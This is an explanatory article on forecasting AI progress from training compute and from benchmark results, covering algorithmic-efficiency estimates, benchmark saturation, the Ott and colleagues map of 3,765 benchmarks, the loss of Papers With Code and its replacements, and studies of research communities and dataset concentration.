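# Measuring AI capabilities as a basis for forecasting AI progress

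## Two starting points for forecasting AI: inputs and measured results

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability. The level may be narrow, such as a given score on a mathematics test, or very broad. The most common broad target is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Some forecasters survey experts or read the odds on prediction markets. Others extend a trend, usually in either the resources used to build AI systems, above all computing power, or the systems' test results.

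Forecasters can get a date from either trend by picking an indicator, estimating how fast it is changing and calculating when it will cross a threshold. Costa (2026) points out in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that this requires a precisely defined target, an axis for measuring progress (such as training compute or calendar time) and a rule for what counts as crossing. Forecasters who start from computing power must still determine what a given amount of it can do, while those who start from test results must determine what a score means.

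### The input route: from computing power to a date

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for frontier models, the most advanced of their day, has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Compute is an attractive indicator because it rests on things people can count, such as chips and dollars. It also helps predict at least one kind of result, because researchers have found "scaling laws" under which a model's error on its training task falls along a predictable curve as compute and data increase.

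Compute alone understates progress, because developers also learn to get more out of each operation. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute they need to reach a given level of capability. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP, and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and better algorithms. Its engineers work out from the older algorithms' scaling curve that matching the 2026 model with those algorithms would have taken 10^26 FLOP. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives an efficiency gain of about three.

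A forecaster can now put the pieces together. Suppose that some level of AI would take R FLOP with today's algorithms, that the largest training run today uses C, and that compute and efficiency grow each year by factors of g and a. The level is then

log(R / C) / log(g × a)

years away. If R is ten thousand times C, compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the answer is about 3.4 years.

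Estimates of a differ widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an earlier estimate of about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023 and arrives at 16- to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates about sixfold. In the example above, sixfold progress shortens the wait to 2.7 years and sixtyfold to 1.6. The estimates differ partly because they define progress differently. MIRI's covers "catch-up" progress, the fall in the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given capability level, and includes training after the first, most general stage. Davidson adds that many innovations help more at larger scale, so an efficiency gain measured on small training runs may not hold for large ones.

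R is the harder number to estimate. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report of 2020, the best-known forecast of this type, took its reference points from estimates of the human brain's computing capacity and put the median arrival of AGI around 2050. Analysts who later fed newer trend data into such models got central estimates around 2030. Sarma and colleagues, whose survey was drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, object that estimates of the brain's capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and that the step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI is "assumed rather than demonstrated". An error in R shifts the forecast less when effective compute grows faster. A tenfold error moves the date by about ten months if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and by nearly six years if it grows 50% a year.

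More elaborate models have the same gap. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic simulation in which investment buys "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, and effective compute determines what share of work tasks AI can automate. Automation raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Users can adjust the requirements for full automation, which makes the uncertainty explicit but doesn't resolve it. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model leaves out the supply and quality of data, reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension, and treats the range of human tasks as simple and fixed.

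The scaling laws do not fill the gap either. They accurately predict a model's error on its training task, or "loss", which for a language model reflects how well it predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of its training. But loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

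Even C, the starting point, is often a guess, because developers keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the training compute of the company's Claude models. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish concluded that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than people had expected, and he attributed much of the recent improvement to algorithms.

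### The measurement route: from test results to a date

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Each question or task in it is called an item. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a system's score is the percentage it answers correctly. The state of the art (SOTA) is the best result reported on a benchmark by a given date. On MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44 percent in 2020, and by 2024 several models had passed 86 percent, compared with roughly 90 percent for human experts.

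Those percentages describe performance, meaning how a system scores on a particular test under particular conditions. Forecasters mostly care about capability, the underlying property that explains how a system performs across many tasks, including tasks that no test includes.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, gives a simple example of forecasting from measured results. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 14 points a year, the next ten points would take a little under nine months, so a forecaster would expect a system to reach 160 in late April 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, scored 161.7. This match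 makes the method look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI calculated the rate of 14 from data that include those same months. A forecaster who had used the rate for non-reasoning models, 6 points a year, would have predicted April 2027.

The arithmetic requires no guess about brains or about how much compute is enough. But nobody can tell from a score of 160 whether a system could do a bookkeeper's job or run a laboratory. The threshold is a point on the test's scale, and somebody has to work out how it relates to abilities like these.

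Costa sets out what stands between the two in an equation, which in shortened form reads

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Here Y is the score, θ the capability of the model and ε random error. The function h is specific to one version of one benchmark. The other letters stand for test conditions, with p for how the testers prompt the model or equip it with tools, r for the computing resources it may use to answer, and j for the judge or scoring procedure. Costa does not estimate the equation from data, but it is useful for showing how many things can change a score while the model stays the same. A larger computing budget will change the score, and so will a new version of the benchmark, unless someone has worked out how to convert scores from the old version to the new one.

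Extending a line of scores into the future runs into two obstacles. The first is saturation, which occurs when the best systems score so near a benchmark's ceiling that the test no longer distinguishes them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found saturation in nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined. A straight line through the MMLU scores above would pass 100 percent during 2025. Real scores can't exceed 100 percent, so they have to flatten, and this flattening doesn't show whether the systems have stopped improving.

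The other obstacle is construct validity, the degree to which a test score supports claims about a construct. A construct is a quantity, such as reasoning ability, that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from test results. Sarma and colleagues mention test questions that had leaked into training data and spurious correlations that inflate apparent performance. A forecaster who extrapolates from such scores projects these faults forward along with the ability.

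An AI system's benchmark results may not show how well it does ordinary work. The research organisation METR expresses results as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled about every seven months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Company work and test tasks differ in kind, so the ratios do not prove that either figure is wrong, but they suggest that a forecaster who applies benchmark horizons to ordinary research work could be badly off. In *AI R&D-relevant model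 capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### How the two routes depend on each other

The two approaches overlap, because calculating a gain in algorithmic efficiency requires holding capability constant, which in turn requires a measure of capability. Epoch AI derived its sixfold figure by combining a scale built from benchmark results with data on training compute, and the MIRI estimate also relies on published capability scores. Forecasts that adjust compute for better algorithms are therefore subject to some of the problems of measuring capability.

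A trend in scores lasts only as long as whatever drives it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's figure, projects its capability scores to October 2028 but warns that the method does not account for what causes the trend. Slower growth in compute could slow the trend, and AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that under OpenAI's compute projection, AI systems would reach one-month tasks at 80 percent reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies, though their model rules out runaway progress from software alone.

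There is little public data for comparing the two starting points. Of the 62 AI systems in Costa's sample, only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. It is therefore still an open question whether systematic measurement of what AI systems can do gives forecasters a better starting point than compute, and if so, for which targets and over what span of time.

### Early efforts to keep a record

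Measured results can rival compute as a basis for forecasting only if someone records them, and in the mid-2010s hardly anyone did so across the whole field. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights nonprofit, started its AI Progress Measurement experiment in 2017 to fill this gap. EFF complained that there was no good single place to find the state of the art on well-specified measures, and it wanted to separate hype from real progress. Its main motive was policy, as it hoped to learn which types of AI it should start to engage with on legal, political and safety questions, early enough that journalists, lawmakers and users would not always be catching up with the technology.

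*Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) is a public notebook that organizes AI results into problems, metrics and measurements. A *problem* is an important category of task, such as image classification. A *metric* is one way to track progress on a problem, usually a test dataset, and a *measurement* is the score of a particular system at a particular time. Eckersley and Nasser merged several older collections, including records of computer chess and speech recognition, and typed in or scraped many results from research papers.

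Eckersley and Nasser had already run into some of the problems that forecasters face now. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, changed its questions every year, so scores from different years were hard to compare. They suggested that the organisers also give each year's questions to the best entrants from earlier years, which would have made the scores comparable. They also saw that a collection of separate tests might miss generality, so they added the metric "Solve all other solved problems in this document, with a single system" and marked it unsolved.

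The project was active during 2017 and has not been updated since, according to a notice on the archived page. EFF had invited outside researchers to contribute, but the notebook depended on people continuing to read papers and copy out the numbers.

A group at Stanford University started the AI Index in the same year, and it is still running. Its annual report presents benchmark results alongside figures on research papers, investment, jobs and legislation, which makes it useful as an overview of the field but poorly suited to close tracking. Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments will come too slowly to inform decisions if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

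Papers With Code, a website founded in 2018, linked research papers to their software and let contributors enter results on leaderboards, tables that rank systems by their score on a benchmark. These leaderboards supplied the data for a map of 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Meta, which had taken over the site, closed it in 2025.

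## The map of 3,765 vision and language benchmarks

Anyone who extrapolates benchmark scores assumes that they change fairly regularly. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) uses the Papers With Code leaderboards to examine how scores had changed in computer vision and natural language processing (NLP). It covers 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks, which are types of problem such as image classification or question answering. Several benchmarks may test the same task.

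### From leaderboards to usable data

Papers With Code got some of its results from software that read papers on the preprint server arXiv, and others from volunteers who typed them in. The volunteers had no common vocabulary. In *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (2022), Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues counted more than 800 names for performance metrics, the measures benchmarks use to report scores. Some metrics had more than 60 variants of a single name. Two members of the group, which overlaps with the team behind the map, spent several months merging the names and arranging the tasks in a hierarchy. Some tasks have two parents in the hierarchy, such as answering questions about an image, which falls under both vision and language.

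Ott and colleagues also had to check whether higher or lower values were better for each metric. They found 662 metrics with one clear direction and 87 that were listed with opposite directions on different leaderboards because of errors in the data. They resolved these conflicts by hand and inverted the metrics for which lower is better, such as error rate, so that an increase always means improvement.

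Cleaning the data could not add missing results. Only 661 of the 1,318 NLP benchmarks and 1,274 of the 2,447 vision benchmarks (51 percent overall) have results from three or more dates. The rest have results from at most two dates, which is too few for a forecaster to extrapolate a useful trend.

Papers With Code also missed many results. To estimate how many, Ott and colleagues drew 20 datasets at random, ten from each field, and found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. They read a random sample of 365. Fourteen of those, or 3.84 percent, reported a new state of the art, which implies about 291 such papers among the 7,595. Papers With Code had state-of-the-art results from 95 papers, roughly a third of that estimate.

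This estimate is loose because it depends on only 14 papers. The sample size allowed for an error of five percentage points, more than the share it was meant to measure. A conventional 95 percent interval around 14 in 365 would put coverage between about a fifth and a little over half.

Ott and colleagues consider a third of the works enough for studying aggregate patterns, and they cite an earlier analysis which found that most of the missing works had few citations. But the gaps could mislead someone who wants to extend a single benchmark's curve. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose by four points a year, from 60 to 76, and the site missed the three results in between. The recorded curve would stay flat for four years and then jump by 16 points.

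### Three shapes of progress

The record score on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, rose steadily for years. The record on UCF101, which tests whether systems can recognize human actions in videos, rose early and then levelled off. The record on PROTEINS, a benchmark for classifying proteins, barely moved for a long time and then rose sharply.

To find out how common these patterns were, Ott and colleagues kept only curves with at least five entries spread over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks (a benchmark with several metrics has several curves). They grouped these curves by shape with a self-organizing map, a type of neural network that places similar data close together without predefined categories.

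| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation followed by a burst | 241 | 22% |

A straight line fitted to the first half of each curve and extended would do reasonably well where growth is steady, but it would overshoot where scores level off early and miss the bursts. The last two shapes account for 57 percent of the curves. The researchers sorted finished curves, whereas a forecaster halfway along a curve can't tell whether a steady rise is about to level off or a flat stretch is about to end. Ott and colleagues conclude that progress in state-of-the-art results "remains rather unpredictable", though they did not make and score any forecasts.

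This is a good reason to distrust the extrapolation of a single curve. It is weaker evidence of how often such extrapolations will fail, because the 654 benchmarks are a non-random 17 percent of the collection. The selection excluded benchmarks that systems mastered and researchers abandoned within a few months, because their curves were too short. It also excluded benchmarks so hard or obscure that hardly anyone reported results, because they had too few points. The shares of the three shapes could look quite different among benchmarks in general.

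Some of the bursts may also be small. To compare the curves, the researchers rescaled each one so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1. A record that rises from 90.0 to 90.2 and then to 91.5 therefore looks the same as one that rises from 20 to 28 and then to 80, although the difference would matter a great deal to a forecaster.

### Why a curve goes flat

Stagnation is a halt in measured progress. Ott and colleagues give three possible causes. Researchers may lack the techniques to do better, which they call technological stagnation. Researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark, which they call research intensity stagnation. Or systems may have reached the benchmark's ceiling, in which case the benchmark is saturated.

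These causes have very different implications for a forecast. If the techniques are missing, the flat line is evidence of what AI systems cannot yet do, although a new method could end it abruptly. If researchers have moved on from the benchmark, current systems may be much better than the record suggests, and running a recent model on the old test could settle the question. If systems have reached the test's ceiling, the flat line doesn't show whether they are still improving.

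The line looks the same in all three cases, so a forecaster needs other evidence, such as the results that did not set a record. If many recent attempts scored just below a flat line, a loss of interest is unlikely. A technical barrier is harder to distinguish from a ceiling, because the ceiling may be below 100 percent if some of the test's official answers are wrong.

The clustering doesn't show which benchmarks are saturated, because the top of each rescaled curve is the best result anyone has reported. A benchmark on which systems are stuck at 40 percent can therefore fall in the same group as one on which they have reached 99 percent. The 378 curves are not a count of saturated benchmarks, which would require a statistical definition such as the one Akhtar and colleagues later proposed.

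### Measuring the size of a step

The missing floors and ceilings also made it difficult to compare gains on different benchmarks. Accuracy nominally runs from 0 to 100 percent, but on a test with two equally common answers, random guessing already scores 50. Ott and colleagues would have liked to establish for each benchmark what a trivial method scores and what human experts score. For the vast majority of benchmarks nobody has collected this information, so they compared each new record with the benchmark's own history instead. They call the resulting quantity relative improvement:

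r = (current result − previous result) / (last result − first result)

If a benchmark's successive records are 55, 58, 64 and 65, the total gain is 10 points, and the three steps get values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If a later system scores 75, the total gain becomes 20 points, which halves the earlier values.

| Record | Gain in points | r if the series ends at 65 | r if the series ends at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
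| 55 | – | – | – |
| 58 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 64 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 65 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 75 | 10 | – | 0.50 |

The values always add up to 1 because the measure divides a benchmark's past gains among the steps that produced them. This is a reasonable way to describe history, but it does not show how much progress remains. When the record stood at 65, the values would have been 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 whether the ceiling was 66 or 100. A forecaster would rather know how much of the remaining gap each step closed. With a ceiling of 100, the step from 65 to 75 closed 10 of the remaining 35 points, or 29 percent. But this calculation requires the ceiling, which the researchers did not have.

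Relative improvement also depends on how often people report results. A benchmark with only two steps averages 0.5 per step, while one with ten averages 0.1, even if its total improvement is far larger. Large values can therefore result from sparse reporting as well as rapid progress.

### The trajectory map and the life-cycle map

Ott and colleagues used relative improvement to draw a trajectory map for each field, with related tasks next to each other. A dash marks the first result on a benchmark, and a diamond, coloured by relative improvement, marks each later record. When a task had several records in one month, they kept only the largest value. They left out benchmarks with results from fewer than three dates.

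In NLP, records first became frequent between 2014 and 2016, in information extraction, sentiment analysis, language modelling and question answering. Once a task was established, new records never stopped entirely. Gains were modest until 2018, and large gains cluster slightly in 2018 and 2019. The researchers suggest that language abilities may have jumped in those years, while the benchmarks still had room to measure the improvement. This is plausible, but the formula could also explain the cluster. It measures each gain as a share of all gains up to the end of the data, so the gains of 2018 and 2019 would also look large if later progress was slow, for example because researchers had turned to newer tests.

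Computer vision started earlier, and work on image classification was already intense in 2013. Notable advances followed in 3D vision from 2016, in image generation from 2017, and in 2018 and 2019 in few-shot learning, in which a system learns from a handful of examples. Ott and colleagues found no simple pattern that fits all the vision tasks.

Their life-cycle map shows what happened to the benchmarks themselves. For each year, it counts how many benchmarks in a task fell into each of four categories:

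- new, with a first result that year
- established, with at least one new record
- established, with no new record or no results at all
- disbanded, with no further results from that year on

Researchers created NLP benchmarks at a growing pace from 2015 to 2018. Fewer new ones appeared in 2020, and those were concentrated in inference and reasoning, probably because models had become more capable there. From 2019, many NLP benchmarks went without a new record, and no type of task was especially affected. Vision benchmarks lasted longer, and researchers were still setting records well into 2021, even on old tasks such as image classification.

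The map uses the same symbol for a benchmark that 20 teams tried and failed to improve on in a given year and one that nobody attempted. Forecasters especially need to tell these cases apart, because the first suggests a technical barrier or a ceiling and the second a loss of interest. The label "disbanded" is also provisional. The number of disbanded benchmarks is highest for 2021, which Ott and colleagues attribute partly to the cutoff of their data. A benchmark with no new results near the end of the series may have been abandoned, or it may have had further results after the cutoff.

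### A few benchmarks hold most of the results

Researchers use benchmarks very unevenly. Among NLP datasets whose first results on Papers With Code date from 2018, the most popular 22 percent appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. In vision the figure was 21 percent. Across datasets of all ages, the top 10 percent in NLP and the top 5 percent in vision appeared in as many papers as the rest.

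Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 little-used ones to see what makes a dataset popular. The median number of papers per dataset was 14 in the popular group and 2 in the unpopular group.

| Attribute | Popular datasets | Unpopular datasets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of task (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Sub-benchmarks (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.015 |
| Had its own leaderboard | 35% | 0% | 0.002 |
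| First or last author at a top company or university | 50% | 20% | 0.024 |
| Launched as part of a competition | 10% | 15% | 0.322 |
| Institutions involved (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.310 |

These are correlations in a sample of 40, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. The link with prestigious institutions is the weakest of the four that reached conventional significance. Still, the pattern suggests that a long, dense record partly reflects convenience, reputation and the habits of the research groups that produce the records, so a benchmark with such a record does not necessarily measure something important.

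In an earlier study, the Vienna group compared the tasks that clinicians said they wanted AI to take over with the existing medical benchmarks. They found no benchmarks for some of the most urgent needs, such as help with documentation and administrative work. A forecaster who relied on benchmarks would have had no results to extrapolate for these tasks.

Ott and colleagues describe their work as a study of benchmarking practice more than of gains in AI capability, and they call the field that would connect benchmark results to real-world impact "very undeveloped". They advise benchmark creators to start from pressing practical needs, to cover several types of task so that a specialized model cannot saturate the test quickly, and to report several metrics instead of a single total. They also mention "living" benchmarks, which people keep updating to delay saturation, but doubt whether these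 are practical enough to become common.

### After 2022

The data come from a Papers With Code export dated 30 July 2022, although the methods section also gives mid-2021 as the end of the extracted results. The paper appeared on 10 November 2022, less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The map therefore does not cover the chatbots that followed, or agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools.

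Developers now test one general-purpose model on many benchmarks at once, so a single release can produce a burst of progress on dozens of them. In the 2022 study, Ott and colleagues treat each benchmark's curve separately, and the shares they report for steady growth, early levelling and bursts may not hold for curves that move together. They did note that methods were already crossing between fields. For example, researchers applied convolutional networks from vision to text and later brought transformers from language to images.

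Updating the map has become harder since Papers With Code closed, less than three years after Ott and colleagues advised benchmark creators to set up their leaderboards there. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) lists historical benchmark tables and leaderboards among the information that was lost and "not fully recoverable". Much of it survives in the *paperswithcode Archive*, a frozen copy on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The archive includes about 2,250 rows of evaluation tables and records of 576,000 papers. Hugging Face states that the files are from the end of July, the month the site closed. They would let someone extend the map by about three years, into the period of chatbots and early agents, but no further.

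Hugging Face introduced the first replacement, Trending Papers, on 28 July 2025, according to its *Changelog* (2025). The page ranks papers by how many stars their code has recently received on the software site GitHub. Stars measure popularity among programmers, and the page did not continue the record of results. *A Guide to Hugging Face's Papers Page* explains that visitors to Papers With Code now land there.

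A narrower replacement for Papers With Code arrived in February 2026, when Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced that benchmark datasets could host leaderboards and that users could submit scores from their own tests. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* points out that Papers With Code accepted results from any platform, whereas Hugging Face requires the model to be publicly available on its own site. Leaderboards with this rule cannot track frontier performance when the best systems are closed.

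In May 2026 Niels Rogge, a Hugging Face employee, relaunched Papers With Code at a new address. A week later the site had about 3,000 results, according to his post *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026), whereas the cleaned database of Blagec and colleagues already had 26,495 in 2021. Rogge started with models supported by Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, and was gradually adding others. The new site accepts blog posts and code repositories as well as papers, and uses AI to extract results from submissions.

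Automatic collection has made it easier to keep such records, but deciding which results belong together is still difficult. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes a leaderboard built from papers on machine learning for data in the form of networks. It warns that the leaderboard may combine results from incompatible test procedures, and that even people find compatibility hard to judge. It also reports that papers often compare new methods with weak versions of old ones. In 57.3 percent of papers with results on a dataset called Cornell, the best known result for a multilayer perceptron, a simple, long-established type of neural network, beat every more elaborate method in the paper. A forecaster who relied on each paper's own comparison would therefore infer progress that had not occurred.

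*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the new public records, instead keeps conflicting results side by side. It provides a shared format for evaluation results and a database that anyone can add to. By 4 May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 aggregate results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each entry can record who ran the test, what software and settings they used, and whether a higher or lower score is better. The Vienna group had to work out that last detail by hand for dozens of metrics.

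Scores for LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta, show why such detail is needed. Different testers reported 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, and Batzner and colleagues trace the gap to the software that ran the test. If a leaderboard kept only one score per model, the choice between these two could have created or erased an apparent jump of about 15 points. The new database keeps both, but it also accepts entries with missing settings, because a stricter rule would have excluded many existing results. Forecasters who use it will still have to decide which scores are comparable before they fit a trend to them.

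## The research communities behind 25 popular benchmarks

Even when all the scores on a benchmark's curve are comparable, the curve depends on who was trying to improve them. *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021) studied the people and institutions behind the record scores.

"Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks" analyzes 25 popular benchmarks from Papers With Code, with around 2,000 results in total. The benchmarks include CIFAR-100, which tests whether systems can sort small images into 100 categories, and SQuAD1.1, which consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. The average of about 80 results per benchmark is high for the site.

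### Who set the records

Each result on Papers With Code comes from a research paper that lists its authors and their institutions. The team used these links to identify communities that extend beyond co-authors. For example, a student in Beijing and an engineer in California who have never written a paper together could belong to the same community if both work with a third researcher.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues cite a 2004 method by Clauset, Newman and Moore for finding communities in large networks. The method starts with each member of the network in its own group. At each step it merges the two groups whose merger most increases modularity, which is high when there are many more links inside the groups than chance would produce. It stops when no merger would increase modularity.

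The team then explored hypotheses about these communities' activity, performance jumps and efficiency. Communities were more likely to improve the state of the art if they spanned several institutions, combined universities with companies and persevered. Communities that included a technology giant such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook were also more likely to succeed, according to the European Commission's *AI research* (2021), a summary by the research centre that co-published the study.

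These are associations with several possible explanations. A large company brings computing power and data, but it may also hire researchers who would have set records anywhere. Perseverance helps simply because each attempt is another chance to set a record. If every attempt has a 5 percent chance, a community that makes two attempts has about a 10 percent chance of setting at least one record. A community that makes 20 has a 64 percent chance, even if its researchers are no better.

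Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that their results apply only to the popular benchmarks they selected. This matters for forecasting because popular benchmarks are by definition the ones many people work on.

The European Commission points out that as a benchmark grows more influential, more careers and project funding come to depend on it. Very quick progress may then be a sign of overfitting, meaning that researchers have tailored their systems to the test and the gains may not carry over to the underlying problem. A forecaster could easily mistake such progress for a breakthrough.

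### Growing concentration on a few datasets

Differences in effort matter more when researchers spread their work unevenly across benchmarks. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) found that they did, and that the imbalance grew between 2015 and 2020. The paper covers 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets across 133 tasks, drawn from Papers With Code records from June 2021.

They measured concentration within each task with the Gini coefficient, which social scientists use to study income inequality:

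G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times papers on the task used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses per dataset. A value of 0 means researchers used all the datasets equally, and a value near 1 means they used one almost exclusively. The formula gives values that are too low when there are few datasets, so Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by n / (n − 1).

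Suppose that papers on a task use one dataset 70 times and three others 10 times each. The differences between all pairs of datasets, counted in both directions, add up to 360. Dividing by 2 × 16 × 25 gives 0.45, and the correction raises this to 0.60. The median for real tasks was also 0.60 by 2020.

Some of the change over time could have come from tasks growing or getting older. Koch and colleagues controlled for both in a regression and still found a predicted rise of 0.113 from 2015 to 2020. In the example, a rise of that size would take the leading dataset from about 62 of the 100 uses to 70.

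Language research was an exception. In every version of the regression, concentration increased less there than in the rest of the data, and only some versions showed any increase. Language researchers also relied much less on datasets that other groups had created for other tasks.

| Field | Share of use that relied on borrowed datasets (median task) | Share of datasets created for the task itself (median task) |
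|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Koch and colleagues suggest that language research communities may be larger and more coherent, or that text may be easier to collect and label, but they leave the question open. The exception is important because many forecasts now concern language models, which came from the field where the trend towards concentration was weakest.

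Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset use across all fields. Image generation is an extreme case of borrowing datasets from other tasks, as only 7.49 percent of its papers tested systems on datasets that researchers had developed for image generation.

Some concentration is useful, since researchers can only compare systems tested on the same benchmark, and large datasets are expensive to build. But concentration also reinforces itself. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, describes how new benchmarks struggle to gain attention because of the authority of established ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites an argument that a dominant benchmark favours methods that suit its quirks. Forecasters therefore have the most data on benchmarks where progress is most likely to reflect specialised effort, and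 little on the rest.

### Two equally difficult benchmarks

A record curve combines what is technically possible with how hard people have tried. An invented example shows how badly this can mislead a forecaster. Benchmarks A and B are equally difficult, and the best system scores 50 percent on each. Every serious attempt removes 2 percent of the remaining errors, so after n attempts the record is

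100 − 50 × 0.98ⁿ

For three years, A attracts 20 attempts a year and B only two. Then A goes out of fashion, and the numbers switch.

| End of year | Attempts on A so far | Record on A | Attempts on B so far | Record on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 66.6 | 2 | 52.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 77.7 | 4 | 53.9 |
| 3 | 60 | 85.1 | 6 | 55.7 |
| 4 | 62 | 85.7 | 26 | 70.4 |
| 5 | 64 | 86.3 | 46 | 80.3 |
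| 6 | 66 | 86.8 | 66 | 86.8 |

At the end of year 3, a forecaster who knows that scores can't exceed 100 percent extends the rate at which errors have been shrinking. Errors on A have fallen by a third each year and errors on B by 4 percent, so the forecast for year 6 is 95.6 on A and 60.8 on B. Both records actually reach 86.8, which makes the forecast about 9 points too high for A and 26 too low for B. The forecaster would probably also have concluded that B was a much harder test.

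The two curves coincide if the forecaster plots the records against the number of attempts instead of the date. To do this, the forecaster needs to count all attempts, including those that failed to set a record, and separately forecast how many attempts people will make.

In practice, techniques developed for A may also work on B, so the first serious attempt on B could produce a large jump. This is one possible cause of the flat stretch and sudden burst that Ott and colleagues described. Researchers also tend to leave benchmarks that look hopeless and move to those where they expect results. A low number of attempts may therefore be evidence that a benchmark is hard, and a forecaster who simply adjusts for effort would discard that evidence.

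### Recording costs beside performance

Three years before the community study, Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, proposed that researchers record what a result cost as well as how good it was. Their list of resources covers data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human labour, computation, network facilities and time. For a user who can put a value on everything, they express the worth of a system as

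U = B(ψ) − Σ Cₓ(rₓ)

where ψ is performance, B the benefit it brings, rₓ the amount of resource x and Cₓ the cost of that amount. A hospital and a phone company would value the same resources differently, so there is usually no single correct value of U.

The 2018 paper therefore also uses a Pareto front, the set of systems that no other system beats on one dimension without being worse on another. Suppose the first system scores 90 percent at a cost of 100 units, a second scores 90 percent at a cost of 10, and a third scores 92 percent at a cost of 1,000. A record curve shows only the two-point gain from the third system. The Pareto front drops the first system and also includes the second, which matched the first system's score at a tenth of the cost.

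Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied this idea to 22 papers on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and compared error with power consumption. Most of the systems were not on the front. They also plotted MNIST errors over time, using data from EFF's notebook, and noticed a cluster of results after 2014 that were worse than human level, which earlier systems had reached. A plot of performance alone doesn't show what these systems contributed. Some may have been cheaper or needed less data.

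Costs also arise at different stages. Some early speech recognition systems needed hours of adjustment for each user, but later ones didn't. If developing a system costs C and adapting it for user j costs Cⱼ, the total for n users is C + ΣCⱼ, and adaptation makes up most of it once there are enough users. A forecaster interested in how quickly a technology will spread would want to know about a fall in Cⱼ, even though it might not change the benchmark score.

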